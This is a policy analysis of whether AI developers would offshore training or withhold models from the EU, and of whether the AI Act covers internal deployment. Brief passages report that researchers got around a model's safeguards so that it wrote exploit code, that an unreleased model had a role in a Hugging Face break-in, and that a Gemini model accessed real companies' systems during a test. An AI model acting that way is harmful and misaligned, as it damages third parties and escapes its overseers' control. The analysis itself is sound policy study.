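Moving training abroad helps a developer avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the training happens. New York's RAISE Act partly depends on location, unlike the Commerce Department's proposal and the AI Act.

Legislators considering a rule that depends on where training happens therefore need to know how easily developers would move training abroad. There is little direct evidence, and much of it comes from copyright law and export controls, not safety rules.

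### The case for expecting flight

OpenAI has said that law affects where companies train. In early 2025 the British government asked developers what would encourage them to train models in the UK. OpenAI wrote in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that companies decide where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that complex, expensive requirements give them a reason to go elsewhere. It also said that American copyright law made possible its Stargate Project, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", which developers argue covers AI training, while in the UK a commercial developer usually needs permission to copy works for training.

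The British record fits this account. The UK government knows of no frontier model being trained in a British data center, according to its assessment of possible copyright reforms, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). British companies developed about 11 percent of the world's notable models in 2010–14, about 3 percent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Even London-based Stability AI says it does all its training outside the UK, according to the think tank Onward.

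But OpenAI was asking for a broad copyright exception when it made this statement, so it had an interest in warning that developers would leave. OpenAI said in the same answer that the UK's energy costs and planning rules for data centers have to be competitive. A company that trains outside the UK may be looking for cheaper power or more chips, and the location alone doesn't show its reason.

The government is similarly cautious in its assessment. It considers copyright law a likely barrier to frontier training but adds that a lack of computing power and high energy costs may also explain the decline. It cites a survey in which about one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocating. More than 25 percent gave better funding and access to a larger market as reasons, and only a little over 10 percent mentioned the regulatory environment. Many companies that consider moving never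 do, and a start-up's decision to move its whole business differs from a large developer's decision to rent foreign chips.

One study cited in the assessment found that technology and hardware firms spend 5.25 percent more on research and development in countries with fair use than in countries with stricter copyright law. This finding is a correlation and concerns research spending in general, not where developers train models. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which accompanies the assessment, predicts that flexible copyright law will attract model development but describes the evidence on copyright's effects in the UK as "limited and uncertain".

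Copyright law may also be a poor guide to how developers would respond to safety rules. A strict copyright law can deprive a developer of much of its training data, which makes the model worse. OpenAI complained that every new round of training would also need a legal review, because more owners might have reserved their rights since the last one. A duty to report a training run has neither effect, because the developer can train the same model on the same data and then has to answer questions about it.

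### The case for expecting developers to stay

The opposing view is that developers choose where to train based on power, chips, staff and security, and that most rules cost too little to change that choice. The British assessment lists research staff, hardware and energy as the main capital costs of training. The market for training data was worth only about 1 percent of global AI investment in 2024.

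Large clusters are also concentrated in a few countries. Pilz, Rahman, Sanders and Heim estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their worldwide dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. The exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity and companies have built much more since. Still, a developer leaving both countries would have had far fewer machines to choose from.

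Because of this concentration, developers would at first have few other places to go if the United States attached duties to training on its territory. A similar British rule would cover hardly any frontier runs, and developers could avoid it by continuing to train where they already do.

Security is another reason for developers to stay. A developer that trains abroad has to trust another country's police, courts and intelligence services with its most valuable asset, the model weights. The host government could demand access to them or seize the machines in a dispute. The risk is much smaller in a close ally than in a country with weak courts, but close allies are also more likely to adopt similar safety rules.

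A developer can move training abroad without persuading its engineers to move, because they can start and steer a run from another continent. People in Britain help to develop frontier models that are trained elsewhere, as the British assessment points out. A rule based on where the engineers work would therefore be harder to avoid than one based on where the chips are.

A strict rule would probably have little effect at first on where developers train, because owners can't move finished data centers. OpenAI describes data centers as long-term commitments of capital and people. The effect could grow over several years as companies choose sites for their next data centers, and those built abroad would stay there even if the rule were repealed. Developers that rent computing power can move sooner if a foreign provider has spare chips. A developer can also spread a training run over several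 sites, so it may not need one foreign data center large enough for the whole run.

### What a reporting duty costs

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $139 million.

The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register a burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. At $200 an hour, a reasonable rate for lawyers and senior engineers, that comes to $1 million. If a similar duty applied only to training in the United States, a developer could avoid it by training abroad. But a foreign site that was 1 percent more expensive would add about $1.4 million to the cost of the run, more than the estimated burden on the whole industry. If 15 companies shared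 that burden equally, each would spend about $67,000 a year, and none of them would save money by moving to a site that was even 0.1 percent more expensive.

Electricity prices matter at least as much. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run needs about 97 million kilowatt-hours. A difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes the cost by about $1 million, which is as much as all developers together spend on paperwork in a year.

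These results do not depend much on the exact assumptions. If the run cost only $70 million, the low end of Jack Clark's rough estimate, a 1 percent difference would still be ten times one company's share of the paperwork. If the Department's estimate of the hours was ten times too low, each of the 15 companies would spend about $670,000 a year, or half a percent of the cost of one run.

Some developers will find a foreign site cheaper, but they would have a reason to go there even without a rule. The reporting duty changes the decision only when the foreign site is more expensive and the difference is smaller than the cost of complying, and the difference between two countries is rarely that small.

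The stronger objection is that a reporting duty costs a developer more than the paperwork. The reports would contain trade secrets, and a developer may fear that the government will leak them or use them to justify stricter rules later. A 1 percent chance of losing secrets worth $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million, or about 7 percent of the cost of the run. A developer with that fear might well pay more to train abroad, but only if it believed its secrets were safer there. The government could also reduce the fear by protecting the reports better. The Defense Production Act already forbids officials to publish such information unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defense.

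### Rules that delay or forbid a run

A rule that delays training can cost a developer far more than one that requires reports. Suppose the developer has reserved the roughly 32,000 chips it needs to finish the same run in 90 days, and a regulator then delays the run for 30 days. If the chips sit idle during the delay, those 30 days cost the developer about $46 million.

The developer may also lose revenue. Suppose the new model would bring in $1 billion a year more than the old one until a competitor overtakes it. If the competitor's release date does not change, a 30-day delay costs a further $82 million. The table compares these costs with those of a reporting duty and an outright ban. For the ban, it assumes that the developer expects a profit of $500 million from the model after paying to train it at home.

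| Rule that applies only to training at home | What the developer saves by leaving | How much more a foreign site could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, with 15 companies sharing the estimated burden | $67,000 | 0.05% |
| Reporting, with one company bearing the whole burden | $1 million | 0.7% |
| 30-day delay with idle chips | $46 million | 33% |
| 30-day delay with idle chips and lost revenue | $128 million | 92% |
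| Ban on the run | $500 million | 360% |

The figures for delay are close to a worst case, because a developer would usually use its chips for other work, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments. It would then lose much less than $46 million, though it would still lose revenue from the delay.

A legislature can also avoid most of the delay by having the review start early. If a regulator reviewed the plans during the six months' notice in the Commerce proposal, a developer that gave notice early enough might not have to wait at all. If the review started only when the developer was ready to train, the developer would have a much stronger reason to leave, even if the regulator asked the same questions.

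Duties to test a model or protect its weights fall somewhere between reporting duties and required delays in how much they encourage developers to move abroad. A careful developer would pay for some testing and protection anyway, so moving would not save that money. A company that fears theft, for example, needs guards and secure networks in any country. These duties give a developer a reason to leave only when they require additional measures that it considers unnecessary.

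A ban is different because no realistic difference in rent or electricity prices would keep the developer at home. Amodei has proposed a power to block risky training. If it covered only training in the United States, the developers it was meant to stop would have the strongest reason to go abroad. A legislature that wants such a power should therefore apply it to developers as well as to training within its territory, and could reinforce it by controlling the supply of chips. To avoid the ban, a developer would then have to move the company as well as the training run beyond the government's reach.

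### Chinese companies in foreign data centers

The clearest observed case of offshoring involves Chinese companies. In April 2025 the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By November, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training models on H20 servers in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Semafor does not name its sources, but other reports describe similar arrangements. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The United States is criminally investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of diverting chips to China, which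 is separate from renting them out abroad.

The US government says that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported this in July. The government can investigate such things better than a journalist can, but it also wanted to show that its export controls needed tightening.

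In November Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center about renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which relied on a CNBC report. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for running finished models but also asked about training. 8,000 Blackwell chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 18 days and one of 10^26 in about six months, assuming each chip does twice as much useful work as an H100. A single European data center could therefore host a run above the AI Act's threshold, though Moonshot was only making inquiries.

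All these companies went abroad to get chips. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, attributes the European inquiries to American law, which limited sales of advanced American chips to China but did not then restrict Chinese companies from renting them elsewhere. No report suggests that Alibaba, ByteDance or Moonshot was trying to avoid a duty to test its models or report its training runs.

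Chinese policy may also have contributed. According to Semafor, the Chinese authorities were forcing AI companies to use domestic chips, and according to Ferreira's article, Moonshot evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. Training abroad may therefore also help a company get around its own government's rules, which is closer to the offshoring that worries safety regulators. But the Chinese rule is industrial policy and, like the American controls, restricts which chips a company can use.

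The Chinese case shows that large companies can quickly arrange to train abroad when they have a strong enough reason. Semafor's report came only seven months after the H20 ban. The case is much weaker evidence about what an American developer would do to avoid a reporting duty. Without foreign data centers, Alibaba would have had to use worse chips. An American company can already use the best chips at home, so it would gain far less by leaving. The Chinese companies' position is closest to the last row of the table above.

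On November 16, 2026, the United States announced its new license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies. That same week, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, which cites two sources. At the prices in the worked example, $150 million would pay for about 75 million chip-hours, enough for a run slightly above 10^26 operations if Moonshot had used them all for training.

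If the report is right, a rule based on where the customer is headquartered can stop an offshore project almost immediately, at least while the data center needs American chips. The rule applied in both Indonesia and Malaysia, so Moonshot could not avoid it by choosing another Southeast Asian country. However, this is a single case, and Moonshot may still find a supplier willing to take the risk.

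### Evidence from environmental rules

Economists have studied for decades whether environmental rules drive factories abroad. Their results are useful here because whether a pollution rule applies usually depends on where a factory is, much as a place-of-training rule would depend on where a data center is.

In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), the economist Rema Hanna measured how American multinationals responded to amendments that tightened the Clean Air Act. The amendments affected some companies much more than others, so she could compare them from 1966 to 1999. The stricter rules led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The most heavily regulated companies did not favor developing countries, which they might have done if they were looking for the weakest rules.

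In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (2022), Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli, Martin and colleagues found no evidence that multinationals subject to the EU's emissions trading system had moved carbon dioxide emissions out of Europe. The system makes power plants and factories hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The study used data from 2007 to 2014 on where multinationals produced their emissions.

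The two results are compatible. Permits were cheap for much of that period, and the EU gave many of them away to industries it thought might leave. The American rules could require a company to install expensive equipment before it opened or expanded a plant. Companies seem to move some production when a rule is costly enough, but even then they keep most of it where it is. This agrees with the worked example, in which the decision depends on the cost of the rule compared with the cost of moving.

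The percentages do not carry over to AI. A developer that rents its chips can move more easily than a steelmaker because it has no plant to abandon and can deliver the finished model over the internet at almost no cost, while a steelmaker has to ship its product back to its customers. These differences suggest that training would move abroad more readily than factories did under a rule of the same relative cost.

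Other differences suggest that AI developers would be less likely to move than manufacturers. Pollution controls can be a substantial part of a factory's annual costs, while the paperwork in the worked example came to less than 1 percent of the cost of a run. Manufacturers could also choose among many countries with suitable workers and ports, but few countries have a spare cluster of 32,000 advanced chips. Hanna also measured the growth of foreign production, and some companies may have expanded abroad without closing anything at home. Still, a single dangerous run that moves abroad could matter more to a safety regulator than the average response of an industry.

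### Evidence that would settle the question

The best test would be to compare where developers trained before and after a country attached duties to training on its territory above a compute threshold. If the rule caused them to leave, runs above the threshold should move abroad while runs just below it stay. If both kinds moved, the more likely cause would be cheaper power or better chips elsewhere. Researchers would also need the prices of the sites each developer considered, since a company that moved to a cheaper site might have done so without the rule.

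No existing law provides a good test. A developer cannot avoid the AI Act by moving a training run, so the lack of much documented avoidance of the Act is almost no evidence about offshoring. New York's law imposes duties so similar to California's that a company based in San Francisco would gain very little by keeping its chips and engineers out of New York.

Governments could collect better data without a new law. The Commerce Department could repeat its January 2024 survey every year and publish only national totals to protect trade secrets. Those totals would show whether American companies were moving their training abroad. Contracts for new data centers would give an earlier warning, because companies sign them years before the first training run.

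The new American chip rule will be a different kind of test once the license deadline for existing data centers passes in February 2027. If those data centers' large Chinese customers then return to Chinese data centers and domestic chips, a rule that follows the developer can largely stop offshoring. If they find data centers that ignore the rule, or foreign clusters built with other suppliers' chips, it will be much harder to argue that a determined developer can't avoid a rule by moving training abroad.

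## Would developers keep a model out of a market to avoid a rule?

Developers cannot avoid the AI Act by training abroad, so one that wanted to escape the Act would have to withhold its model from European customers. The best-known theory of EU regulation predicts that few companies will do this, because the European market is worth too much to them.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argues that the EU sets standards for much of the world by regulating its own market. A foreign company that wants European customers has to meet European standards. Making everything to one standard is often cheaper than making two versions, so people in countries that never adopted the EU rule get the same product. The company may then lobby its own government to adopt the rule, so that competitors who sell only at home bear the same cost. Bradford calls the spread of the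 product standard a de facto Brussels effect and the spread of the law a de jure one.

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions under which companies adopt one market's rules everywhere. The market must be large, and its regulator must be able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move to another country, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be impractical for the company to keep different standards in different markets.

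Bradford thinks companies can rarely afford to give up the EU market. That judgment is about trade in general and may be less true of AI models, because a developer can block users in the EU without closing a factory and restore access a month later.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the draft AI Act. They separated a company's decision to stay in the EU from its decision to sell the European version elsewhere. The decision to stay depends most on the absolute size of the EU market, which determines how much profit the company would give up by leaving. The EU's share of the world market matters more when the company decides whether to sell the European version elsewhere. They tentatively predicted that companies would follow parts of the Act worldwide, but their main subject was AI for sensitive uses such as hiring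 and medical devices. The draft they studied had no duties based on training compute.

### Comply everywhere, make a European version or leave

A developer that stays in the EU market is more likely to comply everywhere if the duty concerns the model itself. If the same weights run in Dublin and Virginia, protecting only the Dublin copy would be pointless, because a thief could steal the other one. The results of a test for dangerous abilities also apply to both copies. A developer that accepts the AI Act's systemic-risk duties for its European business has therefore done most of the work needed to meet them elsewhere.

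A European version makes more sense when the duty applies to the service around the model. For example, a developer can easily show European users a notice that they are talking to a machine and omit it elsewhere.

Watermarks fall between these two kinds of duty. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has required providers of AI systems to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that Anthropic put its text watermark into its models worldwide and linked the decision to the Act. The firm suspects that Anthropic did this partly to save computing power, since running different models in different regions takes a lot of it. That would still be a Brussels effect, because the theory holds that companies comply worldwide partly to avoid the cost of keeping two versions. The watermark slightly affects a model's word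 choice, and some users were angry about it. A developer that complies worldwide can therefore lose goodwill among customers the rule was not meant to protect.

A developer that leaves the EU market may still face some of the Act's duties if people in the EU use its systems' output. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that a single image generated in India and shared on European social media could in theory bring the AI system's provider within the Act. Under Commission guidelines, incidental or unauthorized use should not be enough on its own, but the firm finds it unclear what a provider must do to benefit from this.

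### What leaving would cost

Suppose a model brings in $10 billion a year, 20 percent of it from the EU, and half of that revenue is profit. The developer can work out the cost of leaving as follows:

annual cost of leaving = revenue × EU share × profit margin = $10 billion × 0.20 × 0.50 = $1 billion

Leaving the market would be more profitable than staying only if compliance cost more than $1 billion a year. The margin used in this comparison should exclude the cost of training, because the developer has to train the model for its other customers anyway.

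Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of the AI market at 15 to 22 percent, based on its share of world output, AI spending and software sales. The EU could account for a much smaller share of a particular developer's revenue. The table varies the EU share and holds revenue and margin constant.

| EU share of revenue | Profit lost by leaving for a year | Profit lost by a three-month delay |
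|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 million | $63 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $125 million |
| 15% | $750 million | $188 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | $250 million |
| 22% | $1.1 billion | $275 million |

For comparison, the Commission estimated in 2021 that the draft Act would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk AI system, and a study it commissioned put the figure as high as 17 percent. Even at 17 percent, a developer would have to spend about $5.9 billion a year on development for compliance to cost $1 billion a year. The largest models have different duties, such as risk assessment, and the cost of those duties should not grow in proportion to training compute.

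Leaving would cost more than even the highest fine, which is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million if the model is the company's only product. A company that cared only about money would pay that every year rather than leave, unless the EU provided less than 6 percent of its revenue. The Commission's power to order a model off the market is therefore a stronger threat than the fine.

Rules that delay a release are more likely to keep a model out of Europe, at least for a while. Suppose the Act makes a developer spend an extra month on tests before releasing a model in the EU. Delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer about $417 million in profit, while an EU-only delay would cost about $83 million, so it would probably release the model in the United States first. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected some suppliers to launch in other markets before the EU.

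The cost of such a delay depends on what European customers do in the meantime. If they keep using the developer's older model, and it brings in 80 percent as much as the new one would, a month's delay costs only about $17 million. If a tenth of them switch to a competitor for good, the developer loses a further $100 million a year.

The calculation is different for a free model, which brings in little or no revenue in Europe. Even a small compliance cost or legal risk can make it worth withholding. The same is true for a small developer with few European customers. If its revenue is $100 million and the other figures stay the same, leaving Europe would cost it $10 million a year.

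### Products held back from the EU

Companies have kept several AI products out of the EU since 2023, mostly for a few months.

| Product | When the company held it back | Main legal issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, when it opened in about 180 other countries | Data protection | Released in July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant | June 2024 | Data protection | Text-only version released in March 2025 |
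| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Announced in July 2024 | Data protection | Licenses for Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) excluded the EU |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | Announced in June 2024 | Competition law | Released in March 2025, five months after the United States |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | Competition law | Released in December 2025 |

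Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone outside the EU could download for free, are the clearest case of lasting withdrawal. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's problem was with data protection law, not the AI Act. A month earlier, the Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

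However, Meta planned to release the models in Britain, where data protection law is nearly the same, so the difference may have been in how regulators applied the law. Meta was also campaigning for looser European rules, which gave it a reason to publicize the decision.

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals. It said the law's requirements could force it to weaken its users' privacy and security. One detail supports Apple's account. From October 2024, Europeans could use Apple Intelligence in US English on Macs but not on iPhones. The Commission had brought the iPhone's operating system under the law, but not the Mac's. Data protection law and the AI Act do not distinguish between the two devices, so they would not explain the difference. But the Digital Markets Act does not explain the whole wait for many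 Europeans, because Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish only in the March 2025 update.

These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, after companies had held back four of the five products, and the fifth case concerned competition law. Companies may have been preparing for the Act earlier, but they cited other laws. Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022 that the EU's new platform laws might affect how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would.

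The outcomes fit the break-even example better. Google and Apple had valuable businesses to protect in Europe and released their products there within months. Meta kept excluding the EU from a model it was giving away.

### The June 2026 halt in access to Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could fix flaws in their software, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported. The Commission spent weeks asking for access without success. In May its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

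By early June Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, and the two sides were discussing how to make that access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to approved partners.

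Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

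The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic called the government's order a misunderstanding but complied with it.

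The order did not cover every version. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the April preview. The article also says ENISA was cut off, but the agency was still negotiating and did not have access.

European officials objected at once. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, June 15, 2026). Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order another step toward normalizing cut-offs of foreign services.

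Researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the United States at this level. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to data center investment, backed by credible trade threats.

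Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) found no change for Fable 5 in the Commerce Department's letter. The government lifted the controls on both versions on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide, including in the EU, on July 1, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organizations.

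ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5. Regnier confirmed on September 10 that the agency had received the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had given ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new enforcement powers led to the agreement with Anthropic. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Since Britain is outside the EU, the AI Act is unlikely to be the reason ENISA did not get that version.

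Fable 5 was unavailable in Europe for nearly three weeks in June 2026, but not because of a European rule. Anthropic had released the model in the EU, objected when the US government made it stop, and restored access as soon as it could. American customers lost access too. Anthropic kept selling its other models in Europe, so it remained subject to the AI Act throughout. The limited release of the Mythos preview isn't evidence that Anthropic was avoiding EU rules either, because it also withheld the preview from the American public, on security grounds.

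The episode does show how much more a government can do when the developer is within its reach. The United States switched off a model worldwide in one evening, while the Commission can only stop its sale in the EU. The European reaction may also make the Commission's threat less believable, because officials who had just complained about losing a model would find it awkward to order one off the market.

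### What withholding achieves

A developer that publishes its model's weights can exclude Europe mainly through the license. Meta's license denied the multimodal Llama models to people living in the EU and companies based there, but anyone could get a copy from someone who had downloaded one. Careful companies in the EU would comply with the license but criminals would have no reason to, so the exclusion prevents many useful applications and few dangerous ones.

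Trying to keep a model out of the EU market may not free its developer from the AI Act. Meta's license expressly let Europeans use products that other companies had built on its models, so the license would probably fail the Commission's later test for excluding the EU market.

Withholding a closed model from a market helps prevent harm from local use but does little against an attacker abroad. For example, if European hospitals can't buy a model, their doctors can't get bad advice from it. But *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model if its developer had blocked it in the EU but someone used it to hack systems there.

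The Commission also loses information when a developer stays out of the European market, since it has no provider to ask for test results or incident reports. Withholding only one version of a model should not have this effect. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so once Fable 5 was on sale in Europe, the Commission had a good argument for examining Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, too.

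### How to measure withholding

Announcements alone can't show how often rules keep models out of the EU. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to publicize a withdrawal, and a developer that never planned a European launch announces nothing. Researchers would need a record of every major model, including those released on time, with its release date in each market, the version offered and the reason for any delay.

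Comparing the EU with other markets would help identify the law responsible. Britain has data protection rules much like the EU's, but the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act do not apply there. If a model reaches Britain on time and the EU late, data protection law is a less likely cause, although Meta's case shows that regulators may apply similar laws differently. If the model is late in both, the reason may be data protection, a shortage of computing power or the need to add languages. The Digital Markets Act cannot be the cause if the Commission has not designated the company under it.

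As with offshoring, researchers could also compare models just above and just below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the AI Act's systemic-risk duties keep models out of Europe, those above the threshold should be released there later or less often than those below it. The gap should also have widened when the duties took effect or when the Commission gained the power to enforce them. Few models fall close to the threshold in any year, so researchers might need several years of releases to find a clear pattern.

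The Commission could learn more by using its formal requests for information to ask providers whether they had considered withholding or delaying a model, which rule led them to consider it, and what they expected compliance to cost. Internal launch plans written before a public dispute would be better evidence than a press statement. The requests would not cover developers with no European business, so the Commission would have to rely on their voluntary answers.

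## Do market rules cover a model used only inside the company?

A developer that keeps a model out of every market can still profit from it by letting its own engineers use it. The strongest model may even be worth more in-house than on sale, because it can speed up work on the next one while competitors can't study it. If a law's duties begin with a sale, they may never apply to such a model.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The AI Act's early duties can apply during such a wait if the developer intends to sell the model in the EU. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model the developer never means to release. Pistillo worries most about developers using internal models to research the next generation of models,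 since abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them.

### The unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in

An "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). OpenAI (2026) had already said that it never intended to release the model, a prototype. Only a small number of its staff used the model, for internal research, according to a passage of the report quoted by CyberScoop.

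Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never placed the prototype on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Both can be right, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. OpenAI may have had to report the incident because of that model even if the prototype was outside the Act.

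The prototype's origin could also bring it under the Act. If it came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in Europe, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the prototype would be covered without any argument about internal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the prototype to training runs that began in May and June and used reinforcement learning, which usually starts from a model that has already completed its main pre-training. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with a shared origin but does not prove one.

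Other companies' tests have gone wrong too. Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Sooner or later, an incident will probably involve only an unreleased model that had its own pre-training run. The Commission will then need an argument that the Act covers internal use.

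### The argument against coverage

The Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system. A coding assistant is a system that combines a model with an interface, tools and permission to open files or run programs.

Article 2(1)(a), which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended in July 2026, covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union. It covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The legislature could therefore have covered a company's own use of models, as it did for systems, but it did not. Article 1 likewise provides for rules on the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems, but only on the marketing of general-purpose models.

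Three further provisions protect research:

- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before its provider places it on the market.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider markets it or puts it into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which their developer built them and put them into service.

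In a legal commentary for Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying concludes from the Act's definitions, read together, that the duties to document a model, test it and report incidents apply only if the provider has marketed it. Zhang considers this a structural flaw in a law written for finished models. Such a flaw would be a reason to amend the Act, but a court might well decline to fix it through interpretation.

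### Recital 97 and the developer's own system

The main argument for coverage starts from the fact that engineers rarely use a model on its own. A model needs access to the company's code and computers to write software or run experiments, so the company builds it into a system that provides that access. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, one of Pistillo's examples, is built on Gemini models and has improved Google's data centers, chip designs and the training of the Gemini models themselves.

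Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and then markets the system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Since putting into service includes the company's own use, a developer that gives its staff an in-house coding assistant has, on this reading, placed the model on the market. The duties for general-purpose models then apply even though the company has sold nothing. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) still describes the question as open, while Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

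The argument is weak where it uses a recital to widen an article. Pistillo relies on a Court of Justice ruling that a recital may help interpret a rule. Yet he declines to follow Recital 109, which describes the research exemption more generously than Article 2(6), because a recital cannot override an article. A developer's lawyers could object to Recital 97 on the same ground. The two recitals differ somewhat, because Recital 109 would remove a condition stated in Article 2(6), whereas Recital 97 explains a concept that the articles leave fairly open. But the articles define placing on the market as making a model available "on the Union market", which does not naturally describe giving a tool to one's own employees.

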